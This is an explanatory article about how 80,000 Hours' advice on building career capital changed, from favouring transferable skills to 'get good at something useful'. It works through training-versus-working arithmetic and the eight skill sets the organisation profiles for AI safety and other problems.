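# 80,000 Hours' advice to build career capital through useful skills

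## What career capital is and why the advice changed in 2023

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is named after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Benjamin Todd and others founded it in Oxford in 2011, and it has become one of the main ways people discover effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible with limited time and money. Its staff cover many problems, including global health and animal welfare, but give most weight to existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. By 2022, according to *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, they thought AI safety was probably the most pressing problem. The Hoover Institution wrote in a 2026 note on Todd that 80,000 Hours had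 helped more than 3,000 people into careers working on such problems.

Career capital is anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later. Todd (2016), in *80,000 Hours*, the book version of the organisation's career guide, took the term from the writer Cal Newport and divided career capital into four parts. Since 2023 there have been five, and a programmer two years into a first job might have gained some of each. She has skills and knowledge, such as the ability to write code that other people rely on. She has connections, such as a former manager who would start a project with her. Her credentials include her degree and anything else that works as a signal to an employer, such as a public collection of her code. Her colleagues have probably influenced her character, meaning traits like honesty, humility and good judgement. She also has runway, the length of time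 she could live comfortably with no income. 80,000 Hours recommends at least six months of runway, and 12 to 18 months for the freedom to make a major career change.

80,000 Hours added character to its components of career capital when its staff were worrying more about careers that do harm. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours had held up its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as an example to readers.

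The case for building career capital early is based on how long people take to get good at things. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, the career capital chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide, reports that income usually peaks in a person's 40s and that experts peak between 30 and 60, at around 30 in pure mathematics, 40 in chemistry and 50 in medicine. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson found that expert performance in an established field usually takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. A skill learned at 23 can also be used for more years than one learned at 50. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to put career capital ahead of immediate results in their first job or two, when few people have much impact anyway.

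Some of this evidence is weak. The ages of peak output come from people who reached the top, and the average age of a big company's chief executive (55) is presumably due partly to the wait for the job to open up. The chapter's notes also cite a meta-analysis in which practice explained only a small part of the differences in performance in education and the professions. Still, most 22-year-olds are far from their best, which is reason enough to ask what they should learn.

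### The old advice: stay flexible

Transferable career capital means skills, credentials and connections that are useful in many different jobs. Management is an example, since almost every organisation needs it. Specialist career capital, such as knowledge of malaria, prepares a person for a narrow range of jobs. The 2016 and 2017 guide strongly favoured transferable career capital, which it called "flexible" career capital. Todd warned that failing to build it was one of two common early-career mistakes.

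Todd had several reasons. Nobody can predict the job market. Hardly anyone had been a data scientist ten years earlier, and two researchers had estimated in 2013 that about half of all jobs were at high risk of automation within twenty years. People's interests change more than they expect. Problems change too. Todd pointed out that in the 1960s the main worry was nuclear war, and few people had heard of climate change. People also know least about which job to prepare for at the start of their careers, before they have tried any. One of his examples was Tara, who trained and worked as a pharmacist, decided that she could do more good elsewhere, and found that her specialised knowledge was no use there.

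This reasoning favoured management consulting, because consulting firms train graduates hard, show them several industries, surround them with capable people and have names that impress later employers. Todd suggested it for people who were "really uncertain", but said that anyone with a clearer long-term goal could probably find something better. Many readers seem to have remembered the suggestion without this condition.

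In a December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that some of their engaged readers were focusing on consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups, which staff thought were rarely the best early options for someone set on the organisation's top problems. They blamed the guide for overstressing flexibility, and said that a ranking of careers with consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top had made the problem worse. They reasoned that for a person who already knows which problem to work on, specialist capital in that area is usually worth more than capital that is useful everywhere. Jobs with an immediate impact often build that specialist capital too, so working elsewhere first may gain nothing. They also thought that in some fields a committed, capable person was worth much more now than some years later, which lowers the value of any training that delays the start.

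The guide took almost six more years to reflect this. Staff planned a rewrite for 2018, but Todd had little time to write, and two drafted articles were still unpublished at the end of that year. Staff had only added a note at the top of the old page, which, by the organisation's own account, still misrepresented its views. In November 2019 Todd published *Before committing to management consulting*. He granted that consulting builds highly transferable capital, but argued that top non-profit jobs could match or beat it overall, and that anyone with an offer from one of the three leading firms could probably compete for the most promising entry-level roles elsewhere. By March 2022 the EA Forum's *Career capital*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, listed flexible capital as something 80,000 Hours "used to recommend". The 2023 rewrite therefore mostly updated the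 text to match views that 80,000 Hours already held.

### "Get good at something useful"

80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* says the advice changed because a focus on transferable career capital might lead readers to neglect experience that helps a lot in entering the most impactful jobs. Its two examples are working in an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI systems) and studying synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), which bears on preventing pandemics. Neither looks like the flexible choice to a nervous graduate, but a team trying to make AI systems safe needs people who have worked on such systems, and two years of making presentations for a supermarket chain won't provide that experience.

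The replacement advice was to "get good at something useful". Readers should choose a valuable skill that suits them, find opportunities to practise it, and have concrete back-up plans.

80,000 Hours now relies on those back-up plans where it used to rely on general transferability. Transferability is roughly a skill's average usefulness across all jobs, but a back-up plan needs only one job that the person would accept, so a fairly narrow skill can provide a very good one. For example, someone with a PhD in machine learning, the method of training computers on data that underlies modern AI, might plan to do research on AI safety. If that falls through, 80,000 Hours argues, almost everyone with the degree can find other well-paid work in machine learning. A cosmology PhD offers worse back-up options. Bilal, a student in the 2023 guide, started one, concluded that it would teach him little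 except how to do academic cosmology, and left early to retrain.

The drawback of this swap is that a named back-up can fail for the same reason as the main plan. For example, a collapse in machine learning hiring would make both the safety job and the industry job harder to get. Todd's old argument for flexibility was largely about surprises like this, which nobody can list in advance.

Perhaps for that reason, 80,000 Hours never abandoned transferability. All else being equal, it still counts in a skill's favour, especially early on, when people are least sure where they are going. Many of the next steps in the 2023 guide, such as learning to program or to manage people, could have appeared in the old one. Consulting was still the best route for some. The 2026 edition still lists "transferable" among the marks of a valuable skill, and *Which jobs best advance your career?*, also by 80,000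 Hours, says that people do learn from consulting and similar jobs, though there are often faster routes to the most impactful careers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours dropped the claim that a reader without transferable capital had made a mistake.

One case shows how far the emphasis moved. Staff came across someone choosing between consulting and a career as a magician, with a chance of a national television show in India. They favoured magic because they thought the skills and media connections would be rarer, and so more valuable for work on pressing problems, than those of one more consultant.

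Skills are only one of the five components, and 80,000 Hours puts them first because the others come more easily to a person with something to offer. Good work earns a reputation, which brings introductions. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog post written when 80,000 Hours was talking about a "skill gap", had already disputed this emphasis. It argued that much of the value of getting into Harvard or Y Combinator, a programme for start-up founders, comes from the signal, the network and the money. It added that readers who hear mainly about skills may neglect these benefits and do less good in the long run than if they had followed their default path.

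The 2023 guide contains a good example for the case against putting skills first. Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years working for the Clinton and Obama administrations, got his start by volunteering for Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign. Dukakis lost, but some of the people Kalil had worked for later joined Bill Clinton's campaign. *Career capital*, the corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition, gives the need to accumulate connections as part of the reason people in politics and management peak so late. Putting skills first is probably right for a programmer, but for someone heading into government, it's harder to separate skills from connections.

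### Karnofsky's aptitudes

Part of the new emphasis came from outside the organisation. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and in 2021 he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker and 80,000 Hours' largest funder. That year he published his thoughts on career choice for longtermists, people who give great weight to how the distant future goes. In August he discussed these ideas with Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*.

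80,000 Hours tended at the time to organise its advice around career paths, each leading to a particular role on a particular problem. Others started from a cause, such as AI safety, and looked for a job in it. Karnofsky thought that most people are simply wrong about where they will be in ten years, so a plan with a narrow target will probably miss. He proposed starting from an aptitude, a kind of ability that a person can build in many jobs and later apply to several problems. He listed nine:

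- building, running and boosting organisations
- political and bureaucratic work
- conceptual and empirical research on questions central to longtermism
- communicating ideas to a particular audience
- entrepreneurship
- community building
- software engineering
- information security, the protection of data and systems from intruders
- academia

He admitted that information security and academia are hardly different from career paths, and offered the scheme as a complement to other ways of choosing a career.

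Karnofsky's main argument was that building an aptitude shows people whether work suits them much sooner than pursuing jobs aimed directly at longtermist problems. Those jobs are scarce, and whether one is open at the right moment is partly luck, so a person who applies and gets nothing has learned little about their fit. He asked his interviewer to imagine two project managers. One hopes to pick up the skills for a project-management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no plan beyond finding out whether they are any good at managing projects. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations don't need project managers, but an AI lab has an unusual new job that calls for a good manager. The second manager has spent those years testing whether they are good at managing. Raises, promotions and enthusiastic colleagues are all evidence of that, and a person can get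 them at an ordinary company.

This works better for some of the nine than for others. Civil servants can judge their progress by promotions and by what senior colleagues tell them. Karnofsky found it harder to describe what being on track looks like in community building, and he thought it was a big judgement call for entrepreneurs after the first couple of years. Employers also promote people for doing what the employer wants, which may not be what a pressing problem needs. Karnofsky acknowledged that the method doesn't make the scarce jobs any easier to get. But he argued that people who excel at something meet others who excel, and can do a lot through influence and donations even if they never get a direct job.

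80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* describes the decision to focus on skills as "partly inspired" by discussions with Karnofsky and by his post, with which staff broadly agreed. "Partly" seems accurate, since their complaint about transferable capital dates from 2017, four years before he wrote the post. He probably influenced the advice that replaced it, which starts from an ability and leaves the final job open.

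### The relaunch

80,000 Hours put a trial version of the new guide online in May 2023 and formally relaunched it on 4 September. That autumn, 80,000 Hours also published its first profiles of individual skill sets, including research, policy and software.

The new guide revived the format of an older one, which 80,000 Hours had demoted in 2019 in favour of a "key ideas" series with a more serious tone. Staff expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, and accepted this because they thought the series would appeal more to readers likely to change careers. Time on the site fell more than they had expected. Their user survey then suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have found and used the old guide, which had stayed online. So they brought back its structure and tone and updated the advice. After the trial release, total weekly engagement time on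 the site rose by about 30%.

That figure measures reading, so it doesn't show that anyone ended up in a better career. It also can't separate the effect of the new advice on skills from that of the friendlier format. The survey is more relevant, though the old guide had several more years to reach people who would later change jobs. 80,000 Hours had already learned how hard it is to measure its effect on careers. In 2019 the grant-maker Ajeya Cotra followed up with some of the people behind its biggest reported successes, and estimated that 80,000 Hours' 2018 evaluation had overstated by a factor of two its impact on the career changes it tracked.

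*80,000 Hours' new series on building skills* (Hilton, 2024) announced the full set of eight skill profiles on 14 February 2024. By then the organisation's concern about its readers had nearly reversed since 2017, when it thought too many were building general-purpose career capital. It now wrote that many readers underrated career capital and chose jobs for their immediate impact. Staff thought this was a bad choice for most young people, because some jobs do vastly more good than others and career capital is one of the main ways to get into them. A reader who skips it may do much less good later in exchange for a small gain now.

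## How to choose a skill, and when to stop training

80,000 Hours' 2023 guide has a four-part procedure for choosing a skill and deciding how long to spend on it. It advises readers to choose a skill that is useful for pressing problems, check that it suits them, practise it for years with good mentors, and try to be in the right place at the right time, mostly by joining a new or fast-growing field.

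Credentials and networking come later because, in this scheme, they are ways of selling a skill. Daniel Ziegler's route into AI safety, described in the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' guide, shows roughly how that works. Ziegler left college knowing how to code and emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to enter the field. He then spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 papers and practised building the main algorithms themselves. With that code to show employers, Ziegler got a job on OpenAI's safety team. He knew which skill to learn because Amodei had answered his email, so a contact helped him before he had the skill.

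Simple arithmetic supports the advice about growth. Suppose a company has one manager for every five juniors, and managers stay nine years while juniors stay three. If the company stays the same size, an average of only a third of a management job opens up for every five juniors during their time there, so each has about a one in 15 chance of promotion. If the company doubles in size every three years, 80,000 Hours estimates that the chance rises to about one in three. But small, young organisations are also more likely to be badly run or to run out of money.

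### How much practice matters

The advice to practise for years relies on Ericsson's studies of experts. It has the least support in ordinary professional work, where a meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues, cited in the guide's notes, found that practice explained little of the difference in people's performance. The meta-analysis also found that practice explained more in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones.

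Ericsson answered that few professionals practise deliberately at all, so a study of them can't reveal much. That's plausible, since 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, another chapter of the 2026 edition, reports a correlation of only 0.07 between years of experience and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Doing a job for longer doesn't seem to teach people much. If Ericsson is right, a reader also needs clear feedback and a good mentor, which almost every expert he studied had.

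Ericsson's figure of 10 to 30 years describes established fields such as chess and music. As 80,000 Hours points out in its own notes, newcomers have less to catch up on in a new field. AI safety is a new field, so Ericsson's figure doesn't imply that people can't do useful work in it until they are 40.

The evidence on age has a different weakness, which is that pay may rise with age because of hierarchy as much as competence. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. pointed this out in a 2022 EA Forum post that questioned the focus on career capital. The 2026 edition has some evidence that avoids this problem, because founders don't get their position through promotion. A 50-year-old who starts a company is about twice as likely as a 30-year-old to eventually sell it successfully or list it on the stock market. Older founders presumably also have more savings and contacts, so skill may explain only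 part of the gap, but savings and contacts are career capital too.

If pay reflects skill, people improve fastest when they are young. American workers' earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between the ages of 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, and 0.1% between 45 and 54.

### Why fit decides

80,000 Hours advises readers to choose among the skills it lists mainly by personal fit, meaning how likely they are to learn a skill quickly, stick with it and excel. *The most useful skills for making a difference* argues that each skill on the list is very broad and has many uses, so the difference in usefulness between them is "probably relatively minor". But one person's fit probably varies a lot from skill to skill. Back-up options also count, but less than fit.

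This seems inconsistent with the organisation's belief that a few jobs do far more good than the rest. If jobs differ that much in impact, skills probably do too.

Both can be true if most of the variation is inside each skill. Research leads to some jobs that matter enormously and many that hardly matter, and so does communication, and the two averages could still be close. An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, gives a formula that makes the condition clear:

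total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Fit here means a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by that of the other people likely to take it. Suppose research is on average 1.5 times as useful as organisation-building. Someone should still choose organisation-building if their fit for it is more than 1.5 times their fit for research. So fit should decide between two skills whenever it differs by a larger ratio than usefulness does.

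People in the same field differ a lot in how much they contribute. A study that 80,000 Hours relies on found that the top 10% of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On average, then, each person in the top 10% contributed roughly 17 times as much as each person in the bottom half. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for the gap between skills, but it would have to be huge to match that.

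These differences are in what people ended up achieving, partly by luck, but a 20-year-old has to choose beforehand. The best tests that employers use correlate only about 0.4 with later performance, so they account for about 16% of the variation. If a person can't tell which skill they'd be exceptional at, their expected fit is close to average for every skill, and a fairly modest difference in usefulness could decide the choice. The rule therefore works much better once a person has some experience.

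80,000 Hours accepts that prediction is hard and recommends a "ladder" of tests, starting with the quickest. A person might read about a field for a few hours, talk to several people in it, do a project lasting one to four weeks, and only then commit to an internship or a degree. They can stop when their best guess stops changing. The ladder helps only with fields that a person thinks of testing. A commenter on *New series on building skills*, the forum version of 80,000 Hours' 2024 launch, described choosing mechanical engineering because they were enthusiastic about physics at school. They later found that software and data analysis suited them at least as well, but they had never come across either at school.

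Fit also doesn't determine which job someone should take once they have the skill. Researchers' impact varies partly because they work on different questions, and a brilliant researcher with a trivial question won't do much good.

### Training or working now

The 2023 guide considers someone who could work as an AI safety engineer today but is thinking about a PhD, which might lead to a research job with more impact. She would give up the work she'd otherwise do during the PhD. It would also delay her best work, perhaps until after the arrival of the AI systems it was supposed to make safe. But the guide says it is "not out of the question" that she could have twice as much impact as a researcher.

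A calculation with made-up numbers shows what her decision depends on. Count her output as an engineer as 1 per year, and suppose that T years remain in which safety work can still matter. If she stays in her job, she produces T in total. If she trains for d years at a fraction f of her normal output and then produces m per year, her total is df + m(T − d). Training wins when

T > d(m − f)/(m − 1)

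Suppose the PhD takes five years and doubles her output. If she does nothing useful for safety during it (f = 0), she breaks even ten years after starting it. If she manages half her normal output, she breaks even after 7.5 years. If her thesis is as useful as her job would have been, she needs only five, because she has lost nothing by the time she graduates. A bigger boost can make her break even sooner, but no value of m can make her break even before the PhD ends.

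The formula also fits an example in 80,000 Hours' 2026 edition, which says that a year of training can be worthwhile for someone with only five years ahead of them if it makes them 30% more productive for the other four. The break-even point is 4.3 years, so five years is just enough. In support, the edition notes that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates. But a four-year degree with that payoff would take 12 years to break even. The comparison works better for a student with one year left, because the economist Bryan Caplan has found that the final year alone raises earnings by about 30%.

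The model leaves out several things, and most of them count against the PhD. The biggest is that engineers get better at their jobs too. Suppose she would improve steadily at work and reach 1.5 times her present output after five years, while the PhD would still take her to 2:

| Output during the PhD, compared with her job now | Years needed if she wouldn't improve at work | Years needed if she would |
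|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17.5 |
| Half | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| The same | 5 | 7.5 |

She might also lose interest in doing good while she trains. The 2023 guide mentions informal polls suggesting that the annual risk may be "quite high", and Adekoya and colleagues thought the community had underrated it. If the PhD added a one-in-five chance that she never came back to safety work, it would multiply her later output by only 1.6 on average, instead of 2. If she worked at half output during the PhD, and would not have improved by staying at work, she would then need about nine years to break even instead of 7.5. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in this position go to conferences, volunteer or donate 1% of their income so that they don't lose interest.

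Adding up output also treats every year as equally valuable. That is reasonable for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The 2026 edition says the total amount of this research done before AGI (AI that can do almost any job a person can do on a computer) matters most. Treating every year equally is less reasonable for someone who hopes to influence a treaty. They need to be in a strong position when governments negotiate it, and if they finish training by then, the years of work they missed hardly matter.

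### The machine learning PhD

The numbers above suggest that whether to do a machine learning PhD depends quite a lot on a person's AI timelines, their estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work. Someone who is sure that only four years remain shouldn't start a five-year degree, though it could well be the right choice for someone who expects 30. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote instead that the decision "doesn't depend (much)" on timelines.

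But few people are sure when AI will arrive, and that uncertainty strengthens the case for training. As long as the student has time to finish, the model depends only on the average number of years left. Someone who puts an 80% chance on five years and a 20% chance on 25 expects nine on average, more than the 7.5 that a student at half output needs. So a person could think that AI will probably arrive just as they graduate and still be right to enrol. If they would have improved a lot at work, though, they would need an average of 12.5 years, so they should keep the job.

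Which PhD a student does matters about as much as AI timelines. A student whose supervisor lets them work on safety may break even in half the time of one who has to work on something else. The 2024 statement is fair advice for someone who is very uncertain about timelines and has a good supervisor, but it's wrong for anyone confident that AI will transform the world within about five years.

The median American doctorate takes 5.7 years from the start of the programme, and one project that followed students in science and the humanities found that only 56% had finished within ten years. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, another forum post, adds that students learn slowly because they may wait years to find out whether a project worked, and may see their supervisor only once a week. It recommends direct work for anyone who mainly wants to build skills or credibility.

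Bilal, who left his cosmology PhD, took something like that route. He got a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side, and completed several fellowships before joining Google DeepMind, where he works on interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models). 80,000 Hours notes that this took less time than a PhD would have. Several years after leaving, he applied for PhDs again, this time in machine learning. By then he knew much more about what he'd be giving up and whether he liked the work.

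### Objections about credentials and urgency

In *The career and the community*, Richard Ngo worried that talk of a skill gap would lead people to neglect networks and credentials. His explanation was that the more people rely on explicit arguments about how to do the most good, the more they underrate advantages that are hard to pin down. It is much easier to plan how to learn statistics than how to become well connected in Washington. He also noticed that 80,000 Hours' headline phrases had more influence than the detail underneath them, which could also happen with "get good at something useful".

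The 2026 edition partly addresses his point. It sums up the goal as "get good, and get known", and tells readers they must be able to prove their skills to employers.

Adekoya and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that career capital has no common unit. Money can buy almost anything, but a law degree and a friendship with a senator create different opportunities, and nobody can say how much one is worth in terms of the other. The doubling in the PhD example is therefore a guess, and so is any general claim that young people should build more career capital. They still favoured using the idea to think through particular options. They also cited a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community in which about twice as many people prioritised career capital as prioritised immediate impact. That doesn't fit easily with 80,000 Hours' view in 2024 that many of its readers underrated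 career capital, although its readers are a different group and four years had passed.

The complaint about urgency is the most serious one for people who worry about AI. One reader raised it in a comment on Karnofsky's *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), which set out his list of aptitudes. The reader wrote that the post had probably been bad for their plans, because it gave them the idea that they could carry on with life much as before while developing an aptitude or two. They thought that if many people did this, those people would be very unlikely to solve AI alignment in time, but they also admitted to investing too little in their own long-term career capital.

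Another commenter, Linch, argued that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety. He expected competent people who would drop everything to do better in a crisis than specialists with 10 or 20 years of preparation. Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly in new and neglected areas. But he said that dropping everything doesn't take much practice, and he thought many of the best opportunities in a crisis would go to people who were already senior in AI labs or governments, could run large projects, or had worked with large AI models for years.

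Both are probably right, but about different jobs. A research team can hire a talented 24-year-old after six weeks of study, but no government will put a 24-year-old in charge of a treaty negotiation. 80,000 Hours has since moved somewhat towards the critics' view, and its 2026 edition lists "waiting too long to have an impact" as one of three common career mistakes.

### Planning for three timelines

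In a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd described three ways AI progress could go. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the third, scaling up today's methods becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades. A PhD begun in 2027 would typically end around 2033, which is too late for the first scenario, perhaps too late for the second, and in plenty of time for the third.

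Todd concludes that most people should plan for a scenario somewhat longer than the shortest one. Some people say that everyone should act as if the first scenario is true, because the world would be least prepared for it and so each person's work would count for more. Todd thinks this argument has some force, but a new student can do little before 2029, whereas a person who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or even 100 times a new graduate's ability to help.

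Todd says the best year to aim for is where the curve of a person's rising ability crosses the curve of their falling leverage (how much difference a given amount of help makes). More exactly, a later year is better as long as ability grows faster, in percentage terms, than leverage shrinks. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year, so the future official should aim later unless leverage is falling by more than about a fifth each year. A 50-year-old whose abilities have levelled off doesn't have this reason to wait. Todd therefore tells younger people to lean towards the medium scenario and says established people can focus on the short one.

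He suggests that anyone who wants to work on AI risk take a crash course, talk to as many people in the field as possible, and apply for every suitable job and fellowship. Anyone who gets an offer can take it and keep learning on the job. Many of these jobs are very competitive, and he suggests that those who get no offers spend the next year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, whether in a start-up, in government or on a different problem.

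## The eight skill sets and what each is for in AI safety

The 2023 career guide listed ways to help before 80,000 Hours had a full list of skills. Its chapter *Which jobs help people the most?* describes five ways: research, communicating ideas, earning to give, government and policy, and building organisations. Earning to give means taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra money, typically 20–50% of the salary. For example, Jeff, a Google engineer earning $250,000, gave away half, enough to pay about two charity chief executives.

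The 2024 series kept four of the five and dropped earning to give. That makes sense, because donating is something people do with the income from a skill. Earning to give was never a top recommendation either. Staff thought only about 10% of the people they advised one-on-one should do it, and Jeff himself left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics. It appears in the skill profiles mainly as a back-up option.

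80,000 Hours added four skill sets to the list: software and tech, engineering, experience with an emerging power, and expertise relevant to a top problem. It also put several of Karnofsky's nine aptitudes under broader headings, such as information security under software and community building under communication. 80,000 Hours still included engineering in November 2024, but by August 2026 its main list had only the other seven skill sets.

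### Research

80,000 Hours' *Research skills* describes three kinds of research. Academics answer fairly fundamental questions that their discipline values. Other researchers, often at non-profit institutes like the Centre for the Governance of AI, take on big practical questions that nobody can settle rigorously, such as how hard AI alignment will be. Applied researchers solve more immediate problems, such as how to develop a vaccine or draft a better policy.

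A typical research job in AI safety is interpretability work at an AI company. Neel, whom 80,000 Hours advised, started with a maths degree. He tried internships in academic and industry groups, realised he hated writing papers, and took a job at DeepMind. A PhD isn't always necessary. Chris Olah, another AI researcher, doesn't even have an undergraduate degree.

Students can test their fit with a summer research project. Anyone else can pick a question, write up their current view and ask a researcher to criticise it. The write-up doesn't have to be original at first. Later on, 80,000 Hours suggests checking for these signs of progress:

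- They keep working without a boss or deadlines, which is often the hardest part.
- They have made several points that are new, correct and at least somewhat important.
- Several people whose judgement they respect have learned something from the work.
- They are meeting people who could lead them to funding or a job.

People who are an excellent fit for independent research often get this far in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. Someone who is struggling may just be in the wrong research group, so it's worth trying more than one before giving up.

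80,000 Hours thinks personal fit may matter more in research than in any other skill set. William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested that a researcher's output is the product of several abilities, such as thinking of a good question and noticing when a result is worth having. If there were eight of these abilities, someone 50% better than average at each would produce about 26 times as much as the average researcher (1.5⁸).

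80,000 Hours argues that it's partly possible to identify these people in advance. It cites a study of mathematicians who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad at school. Each extra point they scored was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, a ten-point gap in a contest marked out of 42 is associated with about 30% more papers and 55% more citations. That's a real difference, but it's far smaller than a factor of 26, so most people will have to do some research to find out how good they are at it.

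### Organisation-building

Organisation-building includes management, hiring, fundraising, finance, law and operations (the work that keeps an organisation running). Small organisations mostly want generalists who can do several of these, while those with more than about 50 staff have more use for specialists.

80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* gives an example of what fit looks like. When a colleague asks for access to a document, most people would just grant it, but a natural organisation-builder would also wonder why the colleague didn't already have access, and change how the team shares files.

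The low-effort tests are the usual sequence of a conversation, a short project and an internship. 80,000 Hours then suggests taking a job for 2 to 24 months and being ready to leave if it goes badly. Good signs include a promotion within two years and a boss who, when asked for an honest opinion, puts the person in the top 10% of people they can imagine in the role. Another milestone is multiplying a superior's time by between two and 20, though this seems hard to measure. Founders have a clearer milestone, which is getting into a top start-up incubator. If they can't do that after six months to a year of work, they should consider learning these skills some other way.

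In AI safety, the skill could lead to running a research group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did a PhD in comparative genomics and then became a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risks. He later led the effort to start a similar group in Cambridge, and managed both for a while.

New graduates rarely get jobs at AI safety organisations, which have little time to train anyone and often want people who already know the subject. So 80,000 Hours tells most beginners to learn at any well-run organisation with a good manager, even one that does little good directly. It particularly favours fast-growing tech start-ups. Working at a leading AI company would also be good training, but staff warn that the work might speed up the risks.

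### Policy and political skills

People with policy and political skills know how to get things done in governments and other powerful institutions, or how to influence them from outside, for instance from a think tank. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* uses the story of Frances Kelsey to explain why even new staff can matter. In 1960, a month into her job at the US Food and Drug Administration, she had to review the drug thalidomide. The manufacturer pressed her to approve it, but she insisted on more tests. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, only 17 of them in the United States.

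Kelsey decided what counted as enough evidence under a drug safety law she hadn't written, and officials who apply AI rules will face similar decisions. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that putting policies into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. Someone who prefers drafting could become a congressional staffer and work on AI bills, since staff do most of the detailed writing and negotiating.

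80,000 Hours also makes a very rough estimate of officials' influence by dividing the US government's annual discretionary spending, roughly $1.7 trillion, by the number of people involved. This gives $700,000 per federal employee and $142 million per senior executive or political appointee. The organisation acknowledges in its notes that the method probably overstates the influence of junior staff by a lot. The method also leaves out regulation, which is much of what a government can do about AI.

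People can test their fit for policy by talking to someone in the field for a couple of hours or doing an internship for a couple of months. But they often need to take a real job to find out whether policy suits them, and should be willing to switch after a year or more if it doesn't. The main measure of progress is how fast they advance by the standards of their institution. This can mislead in Congress, where promotions come slowly in the best offices because staff tend to stay, so it helps to ask someone more senior what is normal. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking how sustainable the work feels, because advancement depends a lot on how long a person can stick with it.

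Some people join an institution early and work their way up. Others become experts in something like machine learning before moving into government, sometimes through a fellowship such as Horizon or TechCongress. Both routes are harder for people without US citizenship, which many of the most relevant American posts require or heavily favour.

### Software and tech

Programming is probably the easiest of these skills to try. According to 80,000 Hours' *Software and tech skills*, a complete beginner can take less than 20 minutes to write a program that reminds them to take a break every two hours. They can then take a free online course, build something with friends, and contribute to an open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and improve). AI systems now write programs like these on request, so the exercise is a better test of whether someone enjoys programming than of whether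 they could get hired to do it. In a job, good signs are that teammates come to them for help and that other people can use what they build without asking how.

Machine learning engineering is the most direct route from here into AI safety. Safety researchers need people to build and run their experiments, and many organisations don't draw a clear line between engineers and researchers. Daniel Ziegler had this kind of job at OpenAI. A common first project is to train a small neural network to recognise handwritten characters. The maths is mostly calculus and linear algebra, but 80,000 Hours thinks it matters much less than programming and practical experience.

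One of the main jobs for information security specialists in AI safety is to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's precautions. Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023) calls it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in alignment. He had seen AI companies struggle to find good security staff, and he thought security was the easier path because a beginner can learn from a large profession outside AI. An introductory cybersecurity course, such as Google's, is a cheap way to start.

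### The other four

Someone who wants to communicate ideas can start a blog or podcast this weekend while keeping their job, but it takes much longer to find out whether it's working. 80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas* gives "extremely rough" targets for the first two to four years, such as 5,000 newsletter subscribers or 100,000 views on a typical YouTube video. These are demanding, since fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have even 100,000 subscribers. But a small audience of policymakers could be worth more than a big general one, and some jobs in marketing and public relations don't require a personal following. One job in AI safety is reporting on AI for a newspaper. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists for this and helps pay them while they work in a newsroom.

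Experience with an emerging power mostly means experience with China. It matters for AI safety because governments may need to coordinate on AI, and few people in the West know China well. 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* suggests testing fit with a short visit, such as a month of study there. It also warns that spending a lot of time in China could rule someone out of certain US government jobs, so even a short visit can have a downside.

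After one or two years, a person on track should have a growing network in the country, near-fluency in the language or something equally impressive, and a fairly stable job where they are still learning. This is a lot to achieve, as Chinese alone takes an English speaker about 18 months of full-time study. Country experts will usually need another skill too. For example, someone who knows China and can do research could study its AI policy at a think tank such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

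The engineering skill set covers physical engineering. 80,000 Hours' *Engineering skills* favours biomedical, chemical, and electrical and electronic engineering as the most relevant to pandemics and AI. Some universities let students wait until after the first year to choose a discipline, so they have time to try several. For AI safety, High Impact Engineers' *AI Safety and Governance* suggests studying the hardware that AI systems run on and its supply chains, so that people writing rules for AI know what is feasible.

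However, *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* (Wen, 2024) found that half the engineering jobs listed from October 2022 to February 2024 were in biosecurity. The skills in most demand were in mechanical engineering, which wasn't among the three disciplines that 80,000 Hours preferred.

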